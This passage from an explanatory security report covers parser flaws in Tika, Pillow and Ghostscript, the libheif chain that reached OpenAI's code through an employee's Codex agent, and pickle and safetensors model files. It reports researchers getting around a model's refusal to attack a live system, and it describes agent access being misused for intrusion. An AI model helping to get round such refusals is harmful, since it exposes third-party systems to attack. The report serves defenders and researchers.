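Tika's users had trouble finding out which component to update. The project's first advisory, CVE-2025-54988, named the PDF module because the malicious file enters there. *CVE-2025-66516* (Allison, 2025), a later advisory from the project, announced that both the flaw and the fix were in another module, tika-core. Anyone who had updated only the PDF module was still vulnerable, and a scanner that relied on the first advisory could have reported their system as safe.

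The first advisory also omitted Tika's 1.x versions, in which the PDF code was part of a larger module. The second listed every version of tika-core from 1.13 through 3.2.1 as vulnerable. Companies still running an affected 1.x version therefore had to move to version 3 to get the fix, a much bigger change than a routine update.

Apache scored the flaw 8.4, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-66516* (2025), while ThaiCERT and Security Affairs' *Maximum-severity XXE vulnerability discovered in Apache Tika* reported the maximum of 10.0. Apache's score is lower partly because it classified the attack as local, meaning that the malicious file is opened on the machine itself. That makes sense for a library in isolation, but when a service runs Tika on every upload, the attacker only has to send a PDF.

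### Pillow and Ghostscript

Pillow opens common image formats with its own code and bundled libraries, but it needs a separate program to open EPS, an older format for printed graphics. An EPS file is a program in PostScript, a programming language for describing pages, and software has to run it to produce the picture. Pillow starts the PostScript interpreter Ghostscript to do this and passes it the file's name.

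Like most programs of this kind, Ghostscript receives its options and input file names in the same list. Before version 13.0.0, Pillow added the file's name to this list without checking it, so Ghostscript could treat a specially chosen name as an option, even if the EPS picture itself was harmless. In the worst case, this made Ghostscript run commands from a second file, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Flaw in Python’s Popular Pillow Image Library Allows Code Execution* (2026).

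Version 13.0.0, released on 16 October 2026, fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-112900. vuln.today's *Python Pillow*, a collection of automatic summaries, reports that Pillow now converts the name to an absolute path, the file's full location from the top of the file system. On Linux such a path starts with a slash, so Ghostscript won't process it as an option.

Pillow's maintainers rated the flaw moderate because an attacker has to control the name under which the server opens the file. Its severity score in the CVE record is 9.2 out of 10. The maintainers' rating is reasonable for a service that generates its own file names, but the higher score fits a service that keeps the names its users supply, or an agent that saves attachments under their original names.

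### Earlier hand-offs

Image libraries have long had this problem. *Bug 1094101 (CVE-2014-3007)* (McAllister, 2014) describes a flaw in Pillow and its predecessor PIL that might let attackers run commands through special characters. One fix from that time put quotation marks around text that the library inserted into a command.

ImageTragick, the best-known case, followed in 2016. It affected ImageMagick, which many websites used to resize uploaded pictures. For some formats, ImageMagick ran helper programs, building each command by inserting text from the uploaded file into a template. It did not filter this text properly, so an attacker could add their own commands. Because ImageMagick identified formats by their content, a malicious file could have a name ending in ".jpg".

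In 2023, researchers found that Ghostscript could treat certain file names as commands. Its developers first added a check for one dangerous string at the start of a name, but they had to issue a second patch (Sophos, *Ghostscript bug could allow rogue documents to run system commands*, 2023). Bratus's advice against searching input for known dangerous sequences applies here. Converting the name to an absolute path is a better repair because it doesn't require a complete list of dangerous names.

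A file with a safe name can still carry an attack in its contents. In November 2026, the security firm pwn.ai demonstrated attacks through CVE-2026-125396, a flaw in Ghostscript's code for loading fonts. The code kept using memory after releasing it, and a crafted document could exploit this to turn off the restrictions that normally keep PostScript programs from running commands or accessing files. The Hacker News' *Researchers Demonstrate Ghostscript Sandbox-Escape RCE via Crafted File Uploads in Popular Apps* (2026) reports that pwn.ai ran a command on the server through about ten common applications. Some attacks needed no login, including one through a print job sent to a shared queue and one through an email attachment that the webmail program Roundcube processed when the recipient opened the message.

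Most users of these applications had probably never heard of Ghostscript, an interpreter for the PostScript programming language. ImageMagick, Pillow and libvips can all pass PostScript content to it, even from a file whose name ends in ".png". An agent's developer may therefore believe that the agent accepts only photographs, even though a request for a thumbnail can start Ghostscript.

Ghostscript's developer, Artifex, fixed the flaw on 8 September. Ken Sharp, who handled the repair, called the faulty step "an ancient piece of code well known to be a vulnerability". Copies of Ghostscript inside containers or applications must be updated separately. In mid-November, Debian 12 still had a vulnerable version, and fixes for Amazon's Linux versions were still pending. Park found in 2024 that ChatGPT's data analysis containers ran Debian 12, but there is no public evidence that those containers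 included Ghostscript or that OpenAI still uses them in that form.

An operator who doesn't need EPS files can remove Ghostscript. Pillow then can't open them, so attackers can't exploit the flaws in Ghostscript or in how Pillow passes files to it.

### What a memory-safe language would have prevented

| Software | File type | Layer at fault | Kind of flaw | Privileges at stake | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
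| vLLM | video with JPEG 2000 frames | decoder in OpenCV's copy of FFmpeg, and vLLM's error messages | heap overflow and leaked memory address | those of the model server | vLLM 0.14.1 |
| Unstructured | Outlook email with an attachment | code that saves attachments | path traversal | the loader's permission to write files | Unstructured 0.18.18 |
| Apache Tika | PDF with an XFA form | tika-core | XML external entities | the loader's access to files and the network | tika-core 3.2.2 |
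| Pillow | EPS image | call to Ghostscript | file name treated as an option | those of the program that uses Pillow | Pillow 13.0.0 |

Only the vLLM attack corrupted memory, and even that attack got its leaked address from an ordinary error message. Tika is written in Java and Unstructured in Python, which both check memory accesses automatically, and the faulty call in Pillow was also in Python code. Rewriting them in another memory-safe language would not have prevented any of the three flaws, and neither would compiler checks like those that protected Apple's copy of the Dolby decoder.

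The three flaws are examples of the gap Erik Poll described in how programs pass data on. Unstructured passed a name to the file system, which treated part of it as directions to another folder. Pillow passed a name to Ghostscript, which could read it as an option. In Tika, the XML code followed a reference that should have remained plain data. Each flaw has a precise repair because the receiving system's rules are known, but prompt injection has no such repair, whether its text is visible to human readers or hidden from them.

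Memory-safe languages would still prevent many other flaws in this software. Pillow 13.0.0 also fixed an overflow in the code for FlashPix, an old photo format. Researchers showed that opening a crafted file was enough to run a command if an optional package was installed. Another overflow, in code for saving TIFF images, dated from 2013. Corgea lists a flawed JPEG 2000 library that every ready-made Pillow package had included since version 11.1.0.

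Another overflow could occur when Pillow made a thumbnail of a lossless JPEG. Anthropic found it using Claude, and the advisory reports a crash but no code execution. According to vuln.today, it affects only copies of Pillow built with version 3 of the JPEG library libjpeg-turbo, because version 2 rejects such files. One installation of a given Pillow version can therefore be vulnerable while another is not.

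One of the TIFF flaws was a parser differential within a single program. If a file contained certain properties twice, Pillow and the TIFF library it relies on could use different values, and the decoded image could then include data from neighbouring memory. A recogniser that rejected repeated properties would have prevented this.

### Attacks and exposure

None of the sources reports a real attack using any of the four flaws. CISA listed exploitation of the vLLM flaw as "none" on 3 February 2026, but that was one day after publication, so it is weak evidence about the months since. CISA's entry for the Tika flaw on 15 January 2026 is "poc" (proof of concept), meaning someone had demonstrated an attack. A week after Pillow's October release, The Hacker News reported that there were no known attacks on the flaws that release fixed. Neither Attias nor OSV mentions attacks using the Unstructured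 flaw. Successful attacks could go unnoticed, since a loader that writes an extra file or sends an extra request may still return the expected text.

The number of exposed systems is even less certain. Attias states that 87 percent of Fortune 1000 companies use Unstructured, but doesn't explain where the figure comes from. A company could count as a user if a single team had tried the library, and the figure doesn't show how many companies ran a vulnerable version or let it open Outlook files from strangers. Cyera sells data security products, so it benefits when such a flaw seems widespread.

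Download counts can also overstate the number of vulnerable systems. Attias reports more than 4 million downloads of Unstructured a month, and the security firm OX Security estimates 436 million for Pillow. Automated systems often download a library again each time they build or test a program, so one installation can account for thousands of downloads. The Pillow flaw also requires Ghostscript and a file name that the attacker controls, so a large share of installations must be unaffected.

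Attias's point about indirect use is better supported. LangChain and LlamaIndex, two frameworks for building AI applications, can call Unstructured from inside their own functions, so a developer who searches only their own code for "unstructured" could miss it. By Attias's count, about 10,000 files on the code-sharing site GitHub use Unstructured directly, while about 100,000 use LangChain's document loaders. Many of those loaders don't use Unstructured, so the second number is not a count of vulnerable programs.

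## The image library flaw that reached OpenAI's code through an agent account

Developers can depend on a library they didn't choose, and image libraries spread especially far this way. In September 2023, a flaw in libwebp, Google's library for WebP images, exposed Chrome, Firefox, Edge, Signal's desktop program and many other applications. Attackers had already used it on iPhones in the BLASTPASS exploit chain. Apple and Citizen Lab reported the flaw, CVE-2023-4863, to Google on 6 September, and Google fixed Chrome five days later.

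Most of the other programs needed their own fixes. Slack, Discord and many other desktop chat programs use Electron, a framework that puts a copy of Chrome's engine inside each application, so updating Chrome on the same computer doesn't repair them. These copies can be very old; Discord's was nine major versions behind Chrome in April 2026, according to Hacktron's *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit* (2026). The public record of the flaw added to the delay. Google first described it as a flaw in Chrome, so a developer who used libwebp without Chrome could easily have missed the warning. Two weeks later, Google registered a second CVE number for libwebp, then withdrew it as a duplicate.

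### Why years of fuzzing missed the libwebp flaw

Google had tested libwebp for years through OSS-Fuzz, its free fuzzing service for open-source projects. A modern fuzzer randomly changes sample files, runs the program on each changed file and records which parts of the code run. If a file makes the program run code that earlier files didn't, the fuzzer keeps that file and changes it further.

This feedback makes an enormous difference. Suppose a flaw appears only if a file has three unusual properties, and a random change produces each of them once in a thousand attempts. If each property makes the program run new code, the fuzzer can collect them one at a time:

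3 × 1,000 = 3,000 attempts

If none of them does, the fuzzer has to produce all three at once:

1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000,000 attempts

The libwebp flaw was close to the second case. A lossless WebP image stores common values in a few bits and rare values in more, and the decoder builds several lookup tables to reverse this. The decoder reserved enough memory for the largest valid tables, a size the developers had calculated in advance. An invalid table could need more, but it overran the reserved memory only if the other tables had nearly filled it. The decoder runs the same lines of code for large tables as for small ones, so the fuzzer had no signal that its inputs were getting closer to an overrun. Ben Hawkes, a former head of Google's Project Zero, gave essentially this explanation soon after the fix.

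Version 1.3.2 of libwebp calculates the size of the tables before writing them. In October 2025, Google DeepMind reported that CodeMender, its AI agent for repairing code, had also added bounds checks to parts of the library. The checks use the same compiler option that protected Apple's copy of the Dolby decoder. According to DeepMind, they would have prevented attackers from exploiting the 2023 flaw.

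### From a forum upload to an internal repository

In July 2026, a flaw in another image library, libheif, helped three researchers get into OpenAI's internal code. The library decodes HEIF, a family of formats that includes HEIC, which iPhones use for photos, and AVIF, which is common on websites. The researchers work for Hacktron, a small security firm in India, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026).

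The first failure was in labelling the fix. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) reports that libheif's developers had changed the faulty code the year before but had not documented the change as a security fix. *Von der Backport-Lücke zum OpenAI-Konto* (Cornelißen, 2026) dates the public fix to May 2026, when the flaw received the number CVE-2026-32882.

The label matters because of how Linux distributions handle updates. Debian keeps roughly the same version of each library for years, so that updates don't break other programs, and copies individual security fixes into it. This practice, called backporting, depends on someone recognising which of a library's many changes are security fixes. In July, Debian 12 and 13 both still shipped vulnerable versions of libheif. Debian released its update on 8 August, 81 days after the CVE became public, and also covered eleven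 other libheif flaws in it.

OpenAI's help forum runs on Discourse, an open-source forum program. Discourse's ready-made system image was based on Debian and included Debian's copy of libheif. When a user uploaded a HEIF picture, Discourse passed it to ImageMagick, which passed it to libheif. As with the FFmpeg copy inside vLLM, a scan of Discourse's own dependencies would have missed libheif, as Cornelißen points out.

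The researchers began examining this chain on 23 July. Early on 25 July, they could run code on the forum's server and had administrative access to the forum. At that point they had compromised only the forum, which another company hosted.

The second flaw was OpenAI's own: forum users could log in with their OpenAI account, and the tokens from this login carried far more permissions than a forum needs. Someone who controlled the forum could use the tokens to take over the ChatGPT accounts of people who had logged in there, including OpenAI employees. The same accounts gave access to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Employees had connected Codex to GitHub, where OpenAI keeps its internal code.

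To prove their access without reading confidential code, the researchers had an employee's Codex open a pull request, a proposed change that others can review, in OpenAI's main internal repository. Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did*, adds that the proposal concerned a README, a file of introductory documentation. Nobody accepted the change.

People familiar with the repository said it holds OpenAI's algorithmic secrets but probably not its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), according to 凤凰网's *外媒曝：黑客用Anthropic的Claude入侵了OpenAI* (2026), a Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal report.

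| Failure | Repair | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| libheif's developers did not label a code change as a security fix | public CVE record | 19 May |
| Debian kept shipping the old code | security update | 8 August |
| Discourse's system image contained the old library | patched image, and a sandbox for image processing | 25 to 28 July |
| Forum login tokens also worked for ChatGPT and Codex | narrower permissions, and cancellation of the affected tokens and sessions | 25 July |

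### OpenAI's response

The researchers sent OpenAI their first report between 08:00 and 10:00 UTC on 25 July. They then entered an employee's account in the early afternoon, added the result to their report, and stopped testing at about 15:30. OpenAI confirmed its fix at 22:49, about 14 hours after the first report. The fix narrowed what the tokens allowed and cancelled the affected tokens and sessions, according to OffSeq's *AI-Built Exploit and Sign-In Flaw Opened Path to Internal OpenAI Code* (2026), an automated summary of press coverage.

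OpenAI then reviewed its GitHub records and found "limited" reading of information about private repositories and of code changes. This roughly matches the researchers' statement that they avoided sensitive material, although they, or Codex on their behalf, did read something. OffSeq mentions no confirmed access to Slack messages.

On 1 September, OpenAI paid the researchers 6,500 dollars. It said the reward was only for the login flaw, because its bug bounty programme explicitly excluded tests against the Discourse-hosted forum. The exclusion is understandable, since OpenAI can't authorise attacks on another company's servers, but it left the weakest part of the chain outside the programme. An attacker would have ignored the exclusion, while a researcher who followed it would have had to find the login flaw another way.

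Discourse said it fixed the flaw on 25 July, the day it received the report, while rootxharsh and colleagues date the fix to 27 July and Discourse's public advisory to 28 July. The earlier date may refer to the forums that Discourse hosts. Administrators who run the software themselves have to rebuild the whole installation, because updating through the web interface can leave the old libheif in place.

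### What the agent's access added

A forum server, not an AI agent, opened the malicious image, in the same way that web servers have processed uploaded pictures for decades. The agent mattered because its standing access to OpenAI's code made a flaw in the forum's image handling far more serious.

An intruder with access only to the forum could have read private messages and impersonated users. The login flaw extended that access to employees' ChatGPT accounts, which would have been a serious breach even without agents, since people discuss confidential work in their chats. Through Codex, the intruder could also have reached a code repository and proposed changes to it. Users can also connect these accounts to Slack and email, which the researchers listed among the services they could potentially have reached.

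Defences for document loaders would not have helped, because no document loader processed the file. The attack would have worked even if OpenAI had run every parser in Codex in a perfect sandbox.

Trent considers the login design the main failure and argues that a forum account should never lead to production systems. The researchers also stress that Discourse was incidental, because a break-in at any service with the same OpenAI login would have had the same effect. This is a fair objection to blaming the agent, since companies were using one login for many services long before agents existed, and an overly broad token was always dangerous.

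Connected agents still increase the harm an intruder can do. A user who connects one to GitHub, Slack and a mailbox puts permissions for all three behind one account, where they remain even when the user is not working. An intruder also doesn't need to know how each service works, because the agent carries out requests in plain language. Connections that expire when unused would reduce the danger, as would requiring a new login before the agent can write anything. Code review already limits the harm from a pull request, because someone has to accept it, but it doesn't stop an intruder from reading whatever the agent can access.

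OpenAI has since brought in outside companies to look for this kind of weakness. On 6 November, it announced that Hacktron would test the connections between its systems and third-party services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026). Four days earlier, it had announced a similar exercise with the security company Cathedral, whose researchers will use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's defences.

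### Other products with the same decoder

After the OpenAI case, the researchers spent months looking for other services that decode HEIF and AVIF images from strangers. Hacktron calls the campaign HEIF Heist and names the products below. The last row comes from rootxharsh and colleagues.

| Product | Reported effect | Vendor's notice of a fix |
|---|---|---|
| Discourse | a logged-in user could run code | yes, 28 July |
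| Next.js, a framework for websites | anyone could run code, without logging in | yes, 25 August |
| GitHub Enterprise | a logged-in user could run code | yes, as CVE-2026-19118 |
| Slack | an attacker could run code and obtain files | none cited |
| Meta's main products | an attacker could run code through an image upload | none cited |
| Ruby on Rails, Astro and Gatsby, also web frameworks | the researchers traced libheif to them | none cited |

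Hacktron links only to a video for Slack and an advisory from libheif's developers for Meta. The two companies may still have fixed the flaw, because a company that runs its own servers can fix them without telling anyone. Discourse, Vercel (the company behind Next.js) and GitHub had to notify customers who run the software themselves.

Vercel did more than update the library. Cornelißen reports that Next.js now delivers AVIF images unchanged instead of decoding and resizing them, and that Vercel switched off AVIF processing for the sites it hosts. This makes websites slightly slower but prevents strangers from reaching the decoder through that feature. Google Project Zero had recommended the same kind of fix for the Dolby decoder in automatic transcription.

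More products may be affected. In October, *WordPress HEIC Attack Can Trigger Remote Code Execution* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reported a demonstration against WordPress, which runs a large share of the world's websites, on servers with vulnerable image-processing software. Hacktron expects further memory flaws in these decoders because the format is complex and the code changes quickly. It advises operators to update libheif to version 1.23.2 or later, and to switch off HEIF and AVIF decoding or run it in a short-lived sandbox.

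Some of the attacks took thousands of uploads and repeatedly crashed image processors. As far as the researchers know, only Shopify, which runs online shops, noticed. The others probably had the evidence in their logs. One crash may come from a damaged photograph, but hundreds of crashes on files from one account should trigger an alert. The same applies to crashes in an agent's document loader.

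### What the search cost

The researchers used AI models throughout. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the Discourse system image and asked it to inspect the installed copy of libheif. The model found that Debian's package lacked certain security fixes, but over several sessions it failed to produce an attack that worked against Discourse's normal configuration. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on the evening of 24 July. The researchers gave it the same problem, and it had a first working version of the attack within three hours. By the next morning, the attack worked against a copy of Discourse.

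Trent puts the cost of the whole HEIF Heist campaign at less than 3,000 dollars in model usage, under half of what OpenAI paid for the login flaw alone. The figure excludes the researchers' time, which probably cost more. Earlier, in April 2026, Hacktron used Claude Opus to attack the outdated Chrome engine in Discord, which took a week, 2,283 dollars and about 20 hours of human help when the model got stuck. Google Project Zero estimated the work of exploiting the Dolby flaw at eight person-weeks. The targets and their defences differed too much for an exact comparison, but exploiting flaws clearly takes less human work with a model's help.

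People still made the important decisions. The researchers chose OpenAI as a target, suspected that the forum's login might lead further, and built the test environment. When the model refused to attack someone else's live system, they found a way around the refusal. In their words, "skilled human guidance remained important". They also had access to a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic offers only to approved security professionals, according to 凤凰网.

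That guidance may not be needed for long. Anthropic reported that engineers without formal security training asked Claude Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. Only a month earlier, it had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

Once the researchers had a working attack, the models usually needed one to three days to adapt it to another product. Debian took 81 days to ship a fix that already existed. In October 2026, attackers used newly published PHP flaws to break into a researcher's decoy servers within five days of the emergency patches. A distribution that handles unlabelled fixes by hand can't keep up with attacks this fast. But the first step of the image library attack, in which a model compared a packaged library with the fixes available for it, is just as useful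 to a defender. Debian could run the same check on its packages, and any operator could run it on the system images they use.

### FFmpeg and the question of who repairs

Finding a flaw now often takes less effort than fixing it, and this imbalance has caused a public dispute over FFmpeg, a media library on which volunteers do much of the work. Browsers, phones and streaming services use the library, and vLLM includes it through OpenCV.

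AI systems have found several flaws in FFmpeg. In August 2025, Google announced the first 20 flaws found by Big Sleep, its AI bug hunter, and FFmpeg was among the affected projects. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg's decoder for H.264, one of the most common video formats. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without revealing the problem because, as with libwebp, the error depended on the values. The decoder used the same number to label a part of the picture and to indicate that no part was there, and the two meanings could be confused only in a very unusual file. Anthropic thought this flaw would be hard to exploit.

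Anthropic had reported similar results from Opus 4.6, which found serious flaws, some of them decades old, in projects that had already been fuzzed for years, using millions of hours of computing time. A model can read the code and work out which values would break it, so it doesn't depend on the feedback that a fuzzer needs.

The quarrel became public in the autumn of 2025, over a Big Sleep report about a flaw in FFmpeg's decoder for a 1990s LucasArts video format. FFmpeg's developers said the format mattered for the opening frames of a 1995 Star Wars game. They fixed the flaw and complained on social media about "CVE slop".

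The FFmpeg volunteers object mainly to the labour involved. A company worth trillions of dollars uses AI to search code that people wrote in their spare time, sends them the results, and gives them 90 days before it publishes the details. The company profits from FFmpeg and could afford to fix what it finds, so the volunteers wanted it to send patches or money with its reports. Even trivial reports take up time, because a maintainer has to study each one to tell how serious it is. Other projects had the same problem. In June 2025, Nick Wellnhofer, the unpaid maintainer of the XML library libxml2, announced that he would treat security reports like any other bug report, without secrecy or deadlines.

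Google's defenders replied that the flaw exists whether or not anyone reports it, and that attackers can run similar searches and keep the results to themselves. The flaw can still do harm even though the format is old, because FFmpeg includes the decoder by default and a stranger's file can reach it. Google contributes to open-source security in other ways, including the free fuzzing service that tests FFmpeg.

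Part of the anger was about a rule that Google Project Zero introduced in July 2025. Within a week of reporting a flaw, Project Zero now publicly names the affected product, without technical details. To a volunteer, this looks like extra pressure. Project Zero introduced the rule because a library's fixes can take time to reach the products that contain the library. The libheif fix was delayed in this way, and an early public notice might have prompted Debian and Discourse to look for it.

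Figures from late 2026 support the volunteers' argument about labour. Patches are known for only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic has disclosed, so more reports mostly add to the backlog of unfixed flaws. The companies have accepted part of the criticism. Anthropic says it contributes human-reviewed patches, and acknowledges that small teams or volunteers maintain many of these projects. Google DeepMind's CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source software by October 2025.

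Maintainers still have to check that each patch from an AI system is correct and doesn't break anything else. FFmpeg's developers could save work by leaving decoders that hardly anyone uses out of the standard build. People who want to watch cutscenes from a 1995 game would then have to enable its decoder themselves, but a flaw in that decoder would no longer threaten every server that accepts video.

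## Model files from pickle to safetensors

A trained AI model is also a file that people download from strangers. Few developers train their own model when they can download a suitable one from a public website, and an agent with a command shell can download one too, for example to translate a document. The largest of these websites is Hugging Face, where anyone can upload a model. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) counted about 3.27 million public model repositories there on 26 November 2026.

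Some model files use pickle, Python's own format for saving data, which lets them run code on the computer that loads them even if the loading software has no bugs.

### Pickle

Trail of Bits' *Never a dill moment* (2021) explains that machine learning developers adopted pickle because it comes with Python, lets them interrupt a training run and resume it later, and can save objects of types they defined themselves. Pickle became the default format for model weights in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library.

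A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved data. Python carries them out one by one on a small virtual machine, a computer that exists only in software. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* shows the instructions in a file that stores a single sentence:

| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| PROTO | gives the version of the format |
| FRAME | gives the size of the block that follows |
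| SHORT_BINUNICODE | puts the sentence on the stack |
| MEMOIZE | remembers the sentence in case a later instruction needs it again |
| STOP | ends the program and returns the top item on the stack |

Text and numbers are simple to save in a pickle file, but a developer may also save a layer of a neural network, which Python can rebuild only by calling the code that defines such layers. Pickle therefore has instructions to import a function by name and call it with data from the file. These instructions work with any function Python can import, including those that run operating system commands. Python's *pickle* documentation warns, "Only unpickle data you trust."

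Pickle programs have no loops or branches, so a recogniser could easily check that a file is well formed, but it could not determine what the functions the file imports will do, because they are ordinary Python code.

Pickle is still common. *PickleFuzzer* (Applegate and Kellas, 2026) cites an estimate that 80 percent of openly shared models used it in 2023. It also cites a study in which monthly downloads of pickle models from Hugging Face rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025. Newer models use pickle much less. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle files in 929 (9.3 percent). The most popular of these files, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month.

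### Why scanning is a weak defence

Hugging Face scans every uploaded file with ClamAV, which doesn't detect pickle attacks. A second scan lists the functions that a pickle file imports, without running the file, and highlights suspicious ones. Hugging Face warns that this is "not 100% foolproof".

A scanner can't tell from a function's name what the file uses it for. In tests by Qin and colleagues, PickleScan, a scanner that Hugging Face uses, flagged 177 of 697 harmless models. Hugging Face had also labelled 21 files in their survey "unsafe", but the researchers inspected them by hand and found all 21 harmless. Most were versions of YOLO, a family of models that detect objects in pictures. They legitimately use a general-purpose Python function that also appears in attacks. People who see many false alarms are likely to ignore a real one.

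A scanner can instead flag every function outside a list of approved ones. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes such a list, which the company built from 3,000 files in top Hugging Face repositories. In the company's own test, Fickling caught every malicious file and passed 99 percent of the safe ones. But when Qin and colleagues tested Fickling, it flagged 99.6 percent of safe files. They blame its default list, which allows only a few built-in functions, so the two tests probably used different lists. Trail of Bits also made its malicious samples by inserting code into clean files, and these may be easier to catch than files made by an attacker who has studied the scanner. OSV's *CVE-2026-22608* (2026) records one way to bypass Fickling, using Python modules it did not explicitly block, which version 0.1.7 fixed.

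Even a perfect list fails if the scanner reads the file differently from Python. In early 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models on Hugging Face that PickleScan had missed, probably because of an unusual compression format. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* also reports that PickleScan checked that a file was valid before looking for malicious code, whereas Python carries out each instruction as it reads it. Python can therefore run the malicious part of a damaged file before it reaches the damage.

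### PickleFuzzer

Pickle has no official specification, which makes such parser differentials more likely. Python comes with three programs that read the format: a loader written in Python, a faster loader written in C, and a disassembler that only lists a file's instructions. Every public scanner that Applegate and Kellas knew of relied on the disassembler, so a scanner's result can be wrong when the disassembler reads a file differently from the loaders.

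Applegate and Kellas built PickleFuzzer, which they presented at the LangSec workshop in May 2026, to find disagreements automatically. The fuzzer needed a grammar to generate valid files. Since there was no specification to take one from, the researchers studied the three programs and sorted the instructions into four groups, according to what follows each one:

- nothing
- data of a fixed length
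- a length, then that much data
- data that continues up to an end marker, such as a line break

PickleFuzzer generates a pickle file of up to 20 random instructions by default and gives it to all three programs. It replaces imported functions with harmless stand-ins. It then checks whether only some of the programs report an error, and whether the two loaders finish with the same data in memory. The comparison doesn't require a specification, because a disagreement is worth investigating whichever program is right.

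PickleFuzzer ran once for a week and once for 12 hours and found 14 new discrepancies, each within the first ten minutes of a run. Four of them could defeat scanners such as those on Hugging Face, because the disassembler failed on files that Python could still load. A researcher who did not know these results also found 14 by reading the code for 60 hours. Ten were the same, so even in a format this small, each method missed four that the other found.

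Applegate and Kellas reported all their findings to the Python Software Foundation, and Python's developers had released six fixes by the time the paper came out. The maintainers thought some of the other fixes did not justify the extra checks. Because there was no specification, it was often unclear which program should change. The bug bounty platform huntr paid the researchers 750 dollars for the security findings.

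A website could reduce the danger by treating as unsafe any file that its scanner can't read. This would probably block few legitimate models. Qin and colleagues ran PickleScan on 685 harmless pickle files for which Hugging Face had no scan result, and it could read 98.4 percent of them. The rule would not help if the scanner misinterprets a file without raising an error.

### Stricter loaders and better scanners

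A restricted loader allows only approved functions while it rebuilds the model. The same program checks and runs the instructions, so a separate scanner can't interpret them differently. But the approved list excludes some functions that harmless models need. PickleBall, one such loader, failed on 51 of 252 harmless files, including 36 of 51 YOLO models. Developers who write their own restrictions also make mistakes. Applegate and Kellas cite a study that found insecure restrictions in a quarter of the projects it examined.

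DITTO, the scanner built by Qin and colleagues, uses the machine learning library's own loader to find the pickle instructions, then simulates them without calling any risky function. A language model judges whether the file uses those functions to rebuild a model or to do something else. DITTO caught all 92 malicious files in the researchers' benchmark and wrongly flagged an average of 0.7 percent of the 959 harmless ones. Older scanners did much worse. However, DITTO's language model reads text from the attacker's file, so prompt injection might fool it.

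### The layout of safetensors

Hugging Face developed safetensors to store a model's weights without any code. The weights are grids of numbers called tensors. According to Docs.rs, a file starts with 8 bytes that give the length of a header. The header is in JSON, a text format for structured data, and gives each tensor's number type, shape and position in the rest of the file. The numbers follow the header.

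Take a tiny model with a 2 × 2 tensor called "weight" and a tensor of two numbers called "bias". Each number takes up 4 bytes, a type that the header calls F32. The header could be:

```
{"weight":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]},"bias":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2],"data_offsets":[16,24]}}
```

This text is 120 bytes long, and the whole file is 152 bytes:

| Part | Size in bytes |
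|---|---|
| header length, here 120 | 8 |
| header | 120 |
| the four numbers of "weight" | 16 |
| the two numbers of "bias" | 8 |

A reader can check all of this before it uses any of the numbers:

1. The header length is within the limit of 100 MB, and the file is long enough to contain such a header. 120 bytes passes.
2. The first tensor starts at position 0 of the data, and each later one starts where the previous one ends. Here "weight" ends at 16 and "bias" starts at 16, so there is no gap or overlap.
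3. Each tensor's shape matches its space. For "weight", 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 bytes. For "bias", 2 × 4 = 8 bytes.
4. The last tensor ends where the file ends. The data section has 152 − 8 − 120 = 24 bytes, and "bias" ends at 24.

If the header gave "weight" a shape of 3 × 2, the third check would fail, because that shape needs 24 bytes and only 16 are available. Apple's EXR decoder seems to have lacked such a comparison. The header limit matters because the first 8 bytes can encode an enormous header length. Docs.rs' *Crate safetensors* explains that the limit prevents a malicious file from making the reader process an extremely large JSON text.

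These checks are close to what LangSec researchers recommend.

### The 2023 audit

Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI commissioned an outside review of safetensors before making it their default format. Two consultants from Trail of Bits examined the library for a week in March 2023. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) reports ten findings, three of medium severity and none of high. In *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, EleutherAI emphasises that the auditors found no critical flaw that would let an attacker run code.

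When it was audited, the safetensors library did not check for extra data at the end of a file. An attacker could append a second file in another format, so that one program would load the safetensors model and another would load something else. The auditors demonstrated this with their report, a PDF that also opens as a ZIP archive of such double files. The library now rejects files with trailing data.

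The third check was also flawed because multiplying very large dimensions could overflow, as the counter in Apple's JBIG2 decoder did. A tensor with an impossible shape could therefore seem to match its allotted space. The library is written in Rust, which checks memory accesses, so a program that later used such a tensor would stop instead of reading beyond its memory. The library now detects the overflow.

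Dahlgren and colleagues also criticised the format's documentation. For example, JSON parsers differ in how they handle a repeated name in the safetensors header. Hugging Face's library rejected a header with a repeated name, but an independent reader accepted it, and two other readers might load different tensors from the same file. The auditors recommended a full specification and, in the long term, replacing JSON with a simpler binary header whose parsers could be generated by tools. Hugging Face improved the documentation but kept JSON.

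Hugging Face resolved nine of the ten findings. The exception, a minor one, is that the library still accepts empty tensors, because PyTorch produces them. Another finding was that the tool for converting pickle models to safetensors had to load the pickle file first, which could run malicious code. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation step, but anyone converting a stranger's model still needs a sandbox or a restricted loader.

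Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes safetensors as the default format on the Hugging Face website, used by tens of thousands of models. The project moved to the foundation in April 2026, and its developers are working with the PyTorch team on using the format within PyTorch. Faster loading, as well as security, may have contributed to its success. EleutherAI reported that models loaded around 100 times faster on ordinary processors, and a program can load individual tensors without reading the whole file.

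### GGUF and its readers

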